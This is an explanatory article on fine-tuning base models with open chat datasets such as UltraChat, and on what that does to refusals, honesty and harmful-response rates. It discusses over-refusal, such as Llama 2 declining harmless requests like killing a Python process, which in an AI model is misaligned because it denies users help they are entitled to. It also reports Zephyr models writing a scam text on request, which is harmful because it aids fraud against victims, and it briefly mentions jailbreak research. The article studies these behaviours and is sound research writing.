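# Fine-tuning on open chat datasets such as UltraChat: effects on safety and honesty, and what stays unchanged

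## How a chat corpus turns a base model into an assistant

An open chat dataset is a public collection of conversations between a user and an AI assistant. Developers use these datasets to turn a base model, a language model trained only to predict text, into one that answers questions and follows instructions. One of the largest is UltraChat, which a group centred on Tsinghua University released in 2023. OpenAI's ChatGPT wrote both sides of its dialogues, which number about 1.47 million. In the training, called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to reproduce the example responses one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model that wrote the responses is called the teacher, and the model that learns to imitate them is called the student.

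Fine-tuning on a chat corpus is cheap and works for ordinary conversation. It is harder to say whether the student model also becomes safe and honest. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests and admit some of its limits, so a student model could learn traces of both behaviours from ChatGPT's text, but only if the text contains them and the training picks them up. It therefore matters exactly what the training optimises and who asked the questions.

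### From continuing text to answering

A base model, which has had no assistant training, continues a question as if it were the opening of a document. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model correctly named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights, and the calendar of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model built on the same base, gave the same name, added Bush's dates in office, and stopped after two sentences.

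Both models could supply the fact, and the visible difference is in the form of the reply, above all in whether it ends at the right point. SFT does not account for all of that difference, since Tülu 3 had also gone through preference training (training on comparisons between responses) and reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, SFT gives a model the basic ability to respond reliably in a question-and-answer format, and preference training then adjusts tone and style. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) left untuned LLaMA models out of its test of open-ended instructions because they follow instructions poorly without careful prompting.

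Wang and colleagues also set out the usual training format. They run each dialogue together into one long string. A special marker opens each user turn, another opens each assistant turn, and an end-of-text marker closes each response. The loss, the number that training pushes down, is then

$$L = -\sum_{j} \log p_\theta(t_j \mid t_{<j}) \times \mathbf{1}[t_j \in Y]$$

Here $t_j$ is the token at position $j$, $t_{<j}$ is everything before it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model, with its current weights $\theta$, assigns to $t_j$ at that position. $Y$ is the set of assistant tokens. The last factor is 1 for assistant tokens and 0 for all others. This masks the user's tokens, so they serve as context but the model isn't trained to produce them.

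In a two-turn dialogue, a user asks at what temperature water boils at sea level, and the assistant replies "100 degrees Celsius". The user then asks for the figure in Fahrenheit, and the assistant replies "212 degrees Fahrenheit". If each word counts as one token, and the end marker as another, each reply is four tokens long. The training loss is then a sum of eight terms, because the user's tokens don't count towards it. If the base model gives the four tokens of the first reply probabilities of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.05 (invented figures), their negative natural logarithms are 1.61, 0.69, 0.22 and 3.00, which add up to 5.52. More than half of that comes from the end marker, which a base model is unlikely to produce there. Training adjusts the weights so that all four probabilities rise. If the end marker's probability rises to 0.9, its term shrinks from 3.00 to 0.11, and the model has more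 or less learned to stop after the answer.

The model learns the second reply the same way, except that it now conditions on the whole earlier exchange. "212" becomes likely only because the conversation is about boiling water. The earlier reply is always the teacher's, even where the student would have answered differently.

The formula has no term for truth or harm. If the teacher had written that water boils at 90 degrees, training would push the student toward 90. Refusals are handled the same way as soup recipes. Lambert points out that preference training shows a model which responses to avoid, while SFT only moves it toward text it should produce. So a student can learn to decline a request for burglary tips from a conversation in which the teacher declined one, or by generalising from similar examples. Otherwise it has only whatever tendency to decline the base model already had.

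### The making of UltraChat

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) designed UltraChat to be broad. In *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, they reasoned that the opening line of a dialogue sets its topic and the user then directs how it develops, so they put most of their effort into collecting varied opening lines. They split the work into three sectors.

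The first part of UltraChat holds questions about the world, and its opening lines were produced in two ways. In the first, ChatGPT proposed 30 broad topics, such as technology, food and drink, or money and finance, and then 30 to 50 subtopics for each. It wrote ten questions per subtopic and ten more for each of those questions, which makes between 99,000 and 165,000 in total. The second way started from Wikidata, a public database of people, places and things. Ding and colleagues took the 10,000 entities that occur most often in Wikipedia articles and had five general questions written for each, followed by ten more specific ones and twenty that asked the same kind of question about other subjects. After filtering and sampling, they kept about 500,000 opening lines.

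The second sector covers 20 types of creative and practical writing, including stories, poems, emails, legal documents and program code. ChatGPT wrote instructions for each type, then rewrote about 80% of the instructions in more detail.

For the third sector, help with existing texts, the group took 100,000 passages from C4, a large corpus of web pages, and sorted them by keywords in their web addresses. ChatGPT wrote five instructions for each passage, such as to summarise it, translate it or answer a question about it. The group then used hand-made templates to combine each instruction with its passage, which produced 500,000 opening lines. An earlier preprint by Ding and colleagues gives 10,000 passages, but the later figure is evidently right, because 10,000 passages with five instructions each would produce only 50,000 lines.

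Two instances of ChatGPT then talked to each other for three to seven rounds, one playing the user and the other the assistant. When given only the dialogue so far, the simulated user tended to slip into the assistant's role. The group countered this with prompts that assigned it various personalities and, in the writing sector, with reminders of the conversation's purpose. A final filtering step removed pleasantries such as "Thank you" and the "You're welcome" that followed, to make the simulated users more realistic.

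UltraChat has 1,468,352 dialogues, all in English, averaging 3.8 turns and 1,467 tokens each, or about 2.2 billion tokens in total. Baize, a slightly earlier corpus also generated by using ChatGPT for both sides of each conversation, has 210,311 dialogues averaging 294 tokens. To train their own model, Ding and colleagues cut the UltraChat dialogues into sequences of at most 2,048 tokens and computed the loss only on the assistant's responses, as in the formula above.

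UltraChat contains no human queries, for privacy reasons. This choice probably matters more for safety than anything else in the design. No step in any of the three sectors calls for a harmful request or an unanswerable question. A few such requests may be present, since politics and current events is one of the 30 topics, but a simulated user is unlikely to write them because the ChatGPT instance asking the questions had the same training against harmful text as the one answering.

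In the group's own quality check, annotators scored 500 dialogues for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, giving each response 0, 0.5 or 1. Harmlessness averaged 1.000 in every sector, and honesty averaged 0.992 overall. The honesty figure deserves some caution because annotators could skip dialogues that needed expert knowledge or were hard to verify, and their agreement across all the scores was modest, with a kappa of 0.358 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The harmlessness figure is believable, but hardly anyone in these conversations asked for anything harmful, so a corpus with this score can still contain almost no examples of how to respond to a harmful request.

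### Refusals and disclaimers in the corpus

Nobody appears to have published a count of the refusals or disclaimers in UltraChat, so the available evidence is indirect. A distinction from *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) helps to sort it. The paper defines a refusal as a response that wholly or partly declines an instruction, and divides refusals into those where the model *should not* comply (for example, because the request is illegal or invades someone's privacy) and those where it *cannot* (because it lacks the skill, the information or the means).

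UltraChat certainly contains the second kind. Ding and colleagues' annotators found replies in which ChatGPT explained that it could not do a task, such as composing a song. These replies were most common in the third sector, where the simulated user often asked for information that the passage did not contain, so the corpus includes some unanswerable questions by accident. The helpfulness score in that sector was 0.893, against 0.971 and 0.978 in the other two.

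The corpus also contains disclaimers. One dialogue opens with the user asking how satellite images help environmental monitoring. The reply begins with a statement that an AI language model has no personal opinions or beliefs, which the user had not asked about, and then answers the question in a numbered list. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) found in *ZEPHYR* that a model trained on the whole corpus learned to preface its answers with phrases like "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car. They filtered out such responses when they cut the corpus to about 200,000 dialogues, but did not report how many there were.

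Von Recum and colleagues collected refusals from other datasets, including 4,894 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of logged conversations with real users, 884 from ShareGPT, where people post their own chats, and 120 from Alpaca, a set of 52,002 instructions answered by an earlier OpenAI model. UltraChat was not among their listed sources. They started from known refusals and searched for similar text, so these counts can't be used as totals or refusal rates for the datasets. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) describes Alpaca as largely free of refusals.

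*I'm Afraid I Can't Do That (2023)* tested ChatGPT, the teacher model, on questions from the website Quora. ChatGPT complied with 93% of the sincere questions and 53% of the insincere ones, so how often it refused depended heavily on what people asked. UltraChat's questions, which ChatGPT mostly wrote itself, must be relatively easy to comply with, so the 7% of sincere questions it didn't comply with is probably too high an estimate of UltraChat's refusal rate. But the corpus is so large that even a 1% rate would mean nearly 15,000 dialogues with refusals. UltraChat most likely contains a fair number of "cannot" replies, habitual disclaimers, and few refusals of dangerous requests. Without a count, the claim about dangerous requests is an inference from the corpus's design.

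### Who asked the questions

The three sources of open chat data are simulated users, logs of real people talking to a model, and dialogues in which people write both sides.

| Corpus | Who writes the user's side | Who writes the assistant's side | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 1,468,352 dialogues |
| Baize | ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 210,311 dialogues |
| ShareGPT | People who shared their own chats | Various models | 168,864 examples in the copy used by Wang and colleagues |
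| WildChat | Real users | OpenAI models | About 1 million conversations at first, later 4.8 million |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to a public demo | Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-4, Claude and others | About 1 million conversations |
| OpenAssistant | People | People | 161,443 messages |

Real users ask for things that a simulated user does not. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, ran an automatic moderation score over English conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Depending on the model, between 6% and 34% of first messages in the LMSYS logs scored above a threshold that harmless prompts almost never reach. In WildChat's general traffic, the share ranged from 39% to 82%. The threshold is very low, so a message above it may carry only a trace of risk. Refusals made up about 6% to 22% of assistant turns in the LMSYS logs and 2% to 6% in WildChat's general traffic, including refusals for lack of ability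 as well as for safety.

A student trained on such logs is trained on many refusals, but they are inconsistent. Chat models pick each token partly at random, and Kireyev found cases where two users sent Vicuna-13B exactly the same risky prompt and it refused only one of them. When both conversations are in the training data, the loss is lowest if the student splits its probability between refusing and complying. The refusal labels are also noisy. In the LMSYS logs, about 12% of the turns from an untuned LLaMA 13B were labeled as refusals, which is odd for a model with no training to refuse, but a second automatic judge rejected roughly a quarter of those labels on risky prompts.

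The people in the logs are not typical either. Users of both services agreed to the public release of their conversations, and Kireyev describes them as leaning toward enthusiasts and testers, some of whom were probing the models. The public release of WildChat also leaves out conversations that moderation flagged, which are available only in a restricted version. Training on the public release therefore omits much of the material that could teach a student model to handle risky requests. ShareGPT is also selective, because it contains chats that somebody thought worth sharing.

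Human-written dialogues don't carry a teacher model's mannerisms. They are expensive to produce, so they are few and short. Wang and colleagues used 34,795 OpenAssistant examples, which average 1.6 turns, compared with 3.2 for ShareGPT. The refusals in human-written dialogues depend on the people who wrote them.

### Safety, honesty and the tests for them

Much confusion about these corpora comes from treating several virtues as one. Safety concerns requests that would hurt someone if the model fulfilled them. If a user asks for a letter that will trick a pensioner out of her bank details, the model behaves safely as long as it doesn't write one. The usual measure of safety is the harmful response rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer.

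A model can be safe by refusing, for example by saying it can't help with that letter. The refusal rate is the share of requests in a test set that the model declines. A low refusal rate need not mean a high harmful response rate, because a base model might answer the same request with a rambling list of other people's letters, which isn't a refusal but wouldn't help a fraudster either. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. A standard example is refusing to answer "How do I kill a Python process?", which asks how to stop a computer program. Llama 2's chat version refused so much that it became less usable, and Jain and colleagues think the most likely cause was too many refusals in its training data.

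A model is honest if it asserts only what it has grounds to believe, including about itself, and admits what it does not know. A chatbot that recommends a restaurant and says it ate there last week is being dishonest. Factual accuracy depends only on whether the statements are true. Jain and colleagues give the example of asking when George Orwell wrote "The Invisible Man". A model that answers "1952" is inaccurate, because H. G. Wells wrote the book and published it in 1897. A wild guess stated with confidence is dishonest even if it happens to be accurate, while a model that repeats an error found in every source it saw is inaccurate without being dishonest.

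Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge, for example by saying "I don't know". A model should abstain when someone asks for the name of a clerk that appears only in an undigitised parish register. An abstention can look much like a safety refusal, and researchers do not always separate the two. When Jain and colleagues trained a model to mark its own refusals, the correct reply about Wells counted as a refusal because it rejects the premise of the question. *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* tried to sort more than 2,000 ChatGPT responses into compliance and refusal but found a continuum. It used eight categories, then merged them into two because some were too rare to predict. Refusal rates from different papers may therefore measure different things.

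A model can easily pass one of these tests and fail the rest. A model that answers every message with "I can't help with that" has a harmful response rate of zero and never states a falsehood about the world, but it also refuses every harmless request and answers no factual questions. A model that complies with every request gets a perfect score on over-refusal, but it also complies with harmful requests, such as the one for the letter to the pensioner. Multiple-choice tests of facts usually give no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses does at least as well as one that admits ignorance.

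Researchers use different labels for TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether a model falls for common misconceptions. Wang and colleagues class it as a safety test, alongside a test for hate speech. Ding and colleagues use it in their preprint to measure world knowledge, while Tunstall and colleagues include it in a group of benchmarks for checking that fine-tuning has not damaged reasoning or truthfulness. In its multiple-choice form, it measures factual accuracy on questions chosen to be misleading, so a student model could score ten points higher and still falsely claim to have eaten at a restaurant.

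## Released models trained on UltraChat

Ding and colleagues, who built UltraChat, also trained the first model on it. They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, Meta's 13-billion-parameter base model, and called the result UltraLLaMA. The main competing model was Vicuna-13B, which many people then considered the best open chat model. Vicuna's developers had fine-tuned LLaMA on conversations from ShareGPT, so the two models differ mostly in the chat data used to train them.

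### UltraLLaMA against Vicuna

Ding and colleagues added 300 questions written by GPT-4 to the test questions that Vicuna's developers had used. The new questions covered subjects from common sense and biology to mathematics and creative writing. ChatGPT, which had written UltraLLaMA's training data, scored every answer from 1 to 10, including its own. UltraLLaMA averaged 9.02, Vicuna 8.96 and ChatGPT 9.12.

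The lead over Vicuna is too small to mean much. Next to the averages (9.023 and 8.961 before rounding) are spreads of 0.952 and 0.718, evidently standard deviations across questions. With 300 questions, the standard error of the difference, meaning the amount by which chance alone would typically move it, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.952^2 + 0.718^2}{300}} \approx 0.069$$

The difference is 0.062, or 0.9 standard errors. Including the 80 questions of the Vicuna set raises it to almost exactly one standard error, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out chance. Both models answered the same questions, so their scores probably rise and fall together, and a question-by-question comparison would have a smaller standard error. But the correlation would have to be about 0.8 to bring the gap up to two standard errors. The results by subject are mixed too. Vicuna did better on reasoning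 (9.10 against 8.87), and the two models tied on writing, biology and the harder common-sense questions.

Ding and colleagues also had ChatGPT compare answers side by side. UltraLLaMA's win rate was 13 points higher than Vicuna's, but the order of the answers affected the verdicts so strongly that the group had to randomise it. They say their comparison prompt puts correctness first, but the prompt they printed doesn't mention it. ChatGPT had to give a single score covering quality, helpfulness, level of detail and harmlessness. A judge with those instructions may well favour long answers, which are common in UltraChat. The sample questions include the freezing point of water in Fahrenheit and a dialogue between two photons, which give a model little opportunity to lose points on harmlessness.

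On TruthfulQA, UltraLLaMA and Vicuna, which was trained on ShareGPT, both had an accuracy of 0.54. Each model had to judge candidate answers one at a time as true or false, so random guessing would score about 0.5. Koala, another LLaMA model trained on public dialogues, scored 0.51, and Alpaca scored 0.43. On this evidence, training on UltraChat did not improve a model's ability to tell true statements from popular misconceptions any more than training on ShareGPT did.

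Ding and colleagues reported no test with harmful requests. They wrote only that UltraLLaMA might share the usual problems of language models, including hallucination and misuse.

### What Hugging Face cut from the corpus

The best-known UltraChat model is Zephyr, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. Tunstall and colleagues started from Mistral 7B, a base model that is smaller than LLaMA-13B but stronger, and first trained it on all of UltraChat. The resulting model put capital letters in the wrong places and opened even advice on cleaning a car with "I don't have personal experiences".

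The team traced the stray capitals to grammatical errors in about 5% of the dataset, which was apparently enough for the student to learn them. They repaired the errors with truecasing, a set of rules that restores normal capitalisation. To remove the disclaimers, they applied several filters. The resulting 200k subset keeps roughly one dialogue in seven, but the filters were also meant to favour helpful dialogues, so the size of the cut is a poor measure of how common the disclaimers were.

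Removing the disclaimers may have reduced honesty somewhat. A language model has no personal experiences, so the phrase is true, though irrelevant in an answer about car washing. If a user asks whether the assistant enjoyed *War and Peace*, the same phrase is the honest answer, and a student model needs examples of it to learn when to use it. A filter that searches for the wording can't distinguish these two cases. A more careful filter would also check the question and keep the disclaimer where the user had asked about the assistant's own life or feelings.

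Tunstall and colleagues did not describe their filtering rules in enough detail to show which kind of filter they used. If it was the cruder kind, the 200k subset has lost many of the places where ChatGPT correctly described itself, and a student trained on it would have to rely on the base model's habits. Those habits come from text written mostly by people, so the student might claim human experiences such as enjoying novels. This is a guess, but it is fairly easy to check because both versions of the corpus are public. Anyone could count the phrases and read the questions that came before them.

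The filtering may also have affected safety. In the model card for *zephyr-7b-beta*, the released version of Zephyr, Hugging Face's developers wrote that "removing the in-built alignment of these datasets" made the model more helpful and raised its benchmark score, but also made it likely to produce problematic text when asked. They did not define "in-built alignment" in the card. The phrase could mean disclaimers, refusals or both, in UltraChat or in the preference data that Zephyr also used. If it includes refusals in UltraChat, the filtered subset has even fewer of them than the full corpus, which probably had few refusals of dangerous requests already.

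### What preference training added

After SFT, Tunstall and colleagues trained Zephyr with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training. Their data came from UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts with four model responses each. GPT-4 had rated the responses on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. The team took the best-rated response to each prompt as the preferred one, $y_w$, and picked one of the other three at random as the rejected one, $y_l$. For a prompt $x$, the loss is

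$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is a frozen copy of the model taken after SFT, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant $\beta$, 0.1 for Zephyr, controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 5 and lowers that of the rejected response by 5, the bracket becomes 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the loss drops to 0.31.

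To see what each step contributed, the team trained Mistral 7B in four ways and scored each version on two benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 grades answers in two-turn conversations on a scale of 1 to 10. AlpacaEval measures how often, across 805 questions, GPT-4 prefers the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76% |
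| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then SFT on the best UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |

The model trained without SFT never properly learned the chat format. In one sample, it answered the question and then kept printing empty turn markers. Most of the performance on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval came from SFT on UltraChat. One epoch (one pass through the data) of DPO then added 0.36 points on MT-Bench and 0.42 percentage points on AlpacaEval. Tunstall and colleagues call the gain large on both benchmarks, but the AlpacaEval gain is smaller than the standard error of each win rate, which is about 1.2 points. The released model had three epochs of DPO and scored 7.34 on MT-Bench.

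Those three epochs changed the model a lot. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses, so training can reduce it by making both less likely, provided the rejected one falls faster. Hugging Face's published training log shows that on held-out comparisons, the log-probability of the preferred responses fell by about 45 on average, and that of the rejected ones by about 83. So the released Zephyr's behaviour is weak evidence of how the model behaved after training on UltraChat alone.

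### The scam text message

Tunstall and colleagues say they aimed at helpfulness and did not consider safety, including whether the models produce harmful output or give illegal advice. They print a few of the SFT and DPO models' responses to awkward prompts. Asked for a scam text message, the SFT model wrote that the recipient had won $50,000 in a sweepstake and should reply with their bank details. The DPO model offered a free iPhone in return for personal and bank details, then added a disclaimer, which a fraudster could delete, that the message was fake and for educational purposes.

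Neither model refused, and the SFT model didn't hesitate. The team suggested that adding examples of harmful requests to the DPO step would probably help. With only one response from each model to one prompt, and wording that varies from run to run, the sample shows that these models can write a scam text on request, but not how often they would. In another sample, both models were asked how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. Both rejected the premise, though the SFT model mentioned an "adult-sized helicopter".

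### Outside tests with harmful requests

Estimating rates requires larger tests, and few of these cover a model trained only on UltraChat. The closest is in *Mission Impossible* (2024), a paper mainly about jailbreaks, which are prompts reworded to get around a model's safety training. It also reports results for the same harmful requests without rewording. The paper started from a public SFT model on Hugging Face and used code released by Tunstall and colleagues, so the model was very likely zephyr-7b-sft-full, the version of Zephyr trained only on UltraChat. *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment* (2024) confirms that zephyr-7b-sft-full was trained on the 200k subset, but also reports that many versions of it are in circulation, so the name alone may not identify the exact model.

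This SFT model gave harmful answers to 32.25% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. On the first 100 requests in AdvBench, an older collection, the figure was 6%. These results are too far apart for either to serve as the general harmful response rate of an UltraChat model, and neither is a refusal rate. Still, 6% is low for a model without dedicated safety training, which suggests that the model picked up some reluctance from ChatGPT's text or that Mistral 7B already had some.

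*Mission Impossible* also reports a new DPO run on the same SFT model. The harmful response rate fell to 27.5% on HarmBench and to zero on the AdvBench requests, but the resulting model is not the released Zephyr. The best evidence on the released model comes from *SimpleSafetyTests* (Vidgen, Scherrer and colleagues, 2023), which used 100 blunt requests that almost any model should refuse and had three trained annotators label every answer. Zephyr-7B-β, the version described above, gave unsafe answers to 36% of the requests, compared with 9% for the earlier Zephyr-7B-α.

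| Model | Training after the base model | Requests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public SFT model, probably UltraChat-only | SFT | HarmBench | 32.25% |
| The same model | SFT | 100 from AdvBench | 6% |
| New DPO run in *Mission Impossible* | SFT and DPO | HarmBench | 27.5% |
| The same run | SFT and DPO | 100 from AdvBench | 0% |
| Zephyr-7B-α | SFT and DPO | SimpleSafetyTests | 9% |
| Zephyr-7B-β | SFT and DPO | SimpleSafetyTests | 36% |

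The difference between α and β is far too large to be due to chance, even with only 100 requests. Both are 7-billion-parameter models that went through DPO, and the test results don't show what caused the difference. β did worst on scams and fraud, giving unsafe answers to 55% of those requests, which fits the sample text message. A system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) asking for careful and ethical answers cut β's overall rate from 36% to 17%. Since one instruction halved the rate, β must have some ability to recognise these requests that it evidently doesn't use by default.

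Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) found worse results for Zephyr-7B-β in *SORRY-Bench*, which tested 56 models on 440 unsafe requests, ten in each of 44 categories. The models refused most often in the categories of harassment, child-related crimes and sexual crimes, where they fulfilled only 9% to 11% of requests on average. Zephyr-7B-β fulfilled all the requests in these three categories. This is hard to reconcile with a DPO run on nearly the same recipe that gave no harmful answers on AdvBench, though differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. *SORRY-Bench* counts a response as fulfilment if it gives substantial help, even with disclaimers, and uses a fine-tuned Mistral model as the judge.

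Prompt formatting can also affect how often a model fulfills unsafe requests. Vidgen and colleagues put the plain word "USER" before each request to treat all models alike, although each chat model has its own markers for the start of a turn. When Xie and colleagues left out the proper markers for Llama 2's 7B chat model, the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled rose from 14% to 44%, while the share for Llama 3's models barely changed. Nobody appears to have run this check on Zephyr, so formatting could account for some of the 36%.

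Zephyr-7B-β scored well on factual accuracy. Tunstall and colleagues measured 57.4 on TruthfulQA, against 44.9 for Llama 2's 70B chat model. But Llama 2's 13B chat model gave no unsafe answers in the tests by Vidgen and colleagues, so using TruthfulQA to judge safety would have ranked the two model families in the wrong order.

### Open training data since Zephyr

Researchers have long used the 200k subset because it is public and the SFT model trained on it is easy to download. *Mission Impossible* and *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, for example, use that model as a starting point for new kinds of preference training. Developers of new open models have moved on to mixtures of many datasets. One example is the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the training data along with the weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes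 a recipe that follows Tülu 3: SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, with an emphasis on permissively licensed data.

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the next generation's SFT mixture, Dolci Instruct. It adds examples of function calling (the model invoking outside software), instruction-following and science, along with more prompts from WildChat, a collection of real users' chatbot conversations. The developers also replaced responses by older models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with new ones from GPT-4.1. GPT-3.5 wrote every response in the original UltraChat, so under this policy any UltraChat question added to such a mixture would get a new answer from a different model.

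Changing the teacher model can change which requests are refused in the training data. Xie and colleagues found that the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 fulfilled 27% of their unsafe requests, the November version 11%, and the January 2024 version 16%. GPT-4o, from May 2024, fulfilled 30%, in line with a published OpenAI policy that allows more discussion of sensitive subjects. Students trained on different versions could therefore see quite different refusals, even if the user messages were identical. Findings about UltraChat may not apply to a mixture that pairs the same questions with newer answers.

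### Too many differences at once

In tests by Vidgen and colleagues, the OpenAssistant model, trained on dialogues written by people, gave unsafe answers to 60% of the requests. Dolly, trained on 15,000 human-written instructions, gave them to 69%. The figure was 36% for Zephyr-7B-β, whose training included UltraChat, and 24% for Vicuna, which was trained on logs of real conversations. These differences alone don't show that human-written data makes the least safe models, or that logs of real conversations make safer models than UltraChat does.

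But OpenAssistant and Dolly both started from Pythia, a different base model from Vicuna's LLaMA and Zephyr's Mistral. Zephyr also went through DPO after training on a corpus that its developers had deliberately filtered. Any of these differences, or several together, could have produced the ranking. UltraLLaMA and Vicuna would have made a better comparison because their base models are closely matched and their corpora differ, but Ding and colleagues compared them only on ordinary questions and TruthfulQA. The newer open models are even harder to interpret. SFT for Olmo 3 Instruct started from a model that had already gone through SFT on reasoning problems, rather than from a base model, because the developers found that this improved the results.

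The comparison of SFT and DPO in *Mission Impossible* avoids most of these problems because both results come from the same starting model, but it isolates the effect of DPO, not of UltraChat. Measuring UltraChat's effect would require testing Mistral 7B on the same requests before any fine-tuning, and neither *Mission Impossible* nor Vidgen and colleagues report that result. Without it, we can't tell whether the harmful response rate of 32% after SFT is better or worse than the base model's.

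## Experiments that train one base model on different corpora

Training copies of one base model on different corpora, with the same settings and tests, removes most of the differences that make released models hard to compare. Several groups have run such experiments since 2023, many of them to test one particular idea about what fine-tuning can change.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

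The superficial alignment hypothesis is that a language model gets almost all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining (its original training to predict text), and that later training only teaches it which format to use with people. The idea comes from *LIMA* (2023), which describes fine-tuning a strong base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The model answered a wide range of prompts well, but it was less robust than commercial models, and an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt could often lead to a weak answer.

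If the hypothesis is right, copies of one base model trained on different chat corpora should differ in length, layout and tone but know roughly the same things. Most of the change should come from the first few thousand dialogues. The prediction for safety is less clear. Pretraining has already given the model some idea of which requests are harmful, so if declining a request is just another format, the model could learn it from a few examples, but only if the corpus contains them.

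The trouble is that "knowledge", "abilities" and "format" have no agreed definition here. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, took the hypothesis to mean that a few examples should bring a model to its best performance on a task. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on increasing amounts of data for mathematics, coding, instruction-following and questions that need several steps. Performance $P$ kept rising with the number of examples $D$, roughly as

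$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $b$ is a constant for each model and task. If $b$ were 5 (an invented figure), doubling the data would raise accuracy by about 15% of its previous value, however much data the model had already seen. The group also had GPT-4o sort the models' wrong answers by type of mistake. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall as the data grew.

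In another test, they trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 worked school maths problems. The first solved 14.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a school maths test, and the second solved 46.5%. The second model seems to have learned a skill from fine-tuning, but it also learned a layout that makes the arithmetic easier, because the worked solutions split each problem into smaller questions. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether such a layout counts as a format or a skill.

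Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to remove the vagueness by measuring how much information it takes to adapt a model. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at a target score $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P} \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta \,\}$$

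Here $P$ is a computer program that can use the model, and $\text{len}(P)$ is its length in bits. The program might contain a prompt, some examples to fine-tune on, or a set of changes to the weights. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks need a very long program without the model and a short one with it.

The tests used three base models from 2025. Without any help, the models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. The largest, Olmo 3 32B, solved 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) and 78.4% with one of 151 kilobytes. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo 3 7B's score from 22.6 to 34.4 on a standard scale.

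This also lets Vergara-Browne and colleagues answer Raghavendra and colleagues. Reaching the highest score on a task may require far more information, but reaching most of the performance can still require little. That is fair, though it makes the hypothesis harder to refute, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues decline to say how short a program or how high a score would count. One of their results also fits the hypothesis poorly. The developers' post-training of another model, SmolLM3, raised the best GSM8K score that any program achieved from 58.4% to 82.8%, so it did more than make existing performance easier to reach. That post-training included GSM8K's training problems, which may explain part of the gain.

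Even if the new version is true, it explains little about what a large corpus adds once a model has learned the format. If UltraChat compresses to two bits per token, which is a guess, its 2.2 billion tokens would take up about 550 megabytes, several thousand times the size of the 151-kilobyte program. That much data could contain many facts, habits and mistakes, but only experiments can show how much of this a student model picks up.

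### ChatGPT's style without its knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues ran the best-known of these experiments for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Their main corpus combined about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, 27,000 answers from a public dataset that compares ChatGPT with human experts, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord. They computed the loss only on the assistant's text, as was done in training on UltraChat.

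About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. More training data barely improved the ratings, but a larger base model raised them.

The group also measured how closely LLaMA's style came to match ChatGPT's. To get a rough upper limit, they measured how closely the style of a second ChatGPT answer matched the first.

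| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list where ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph where ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

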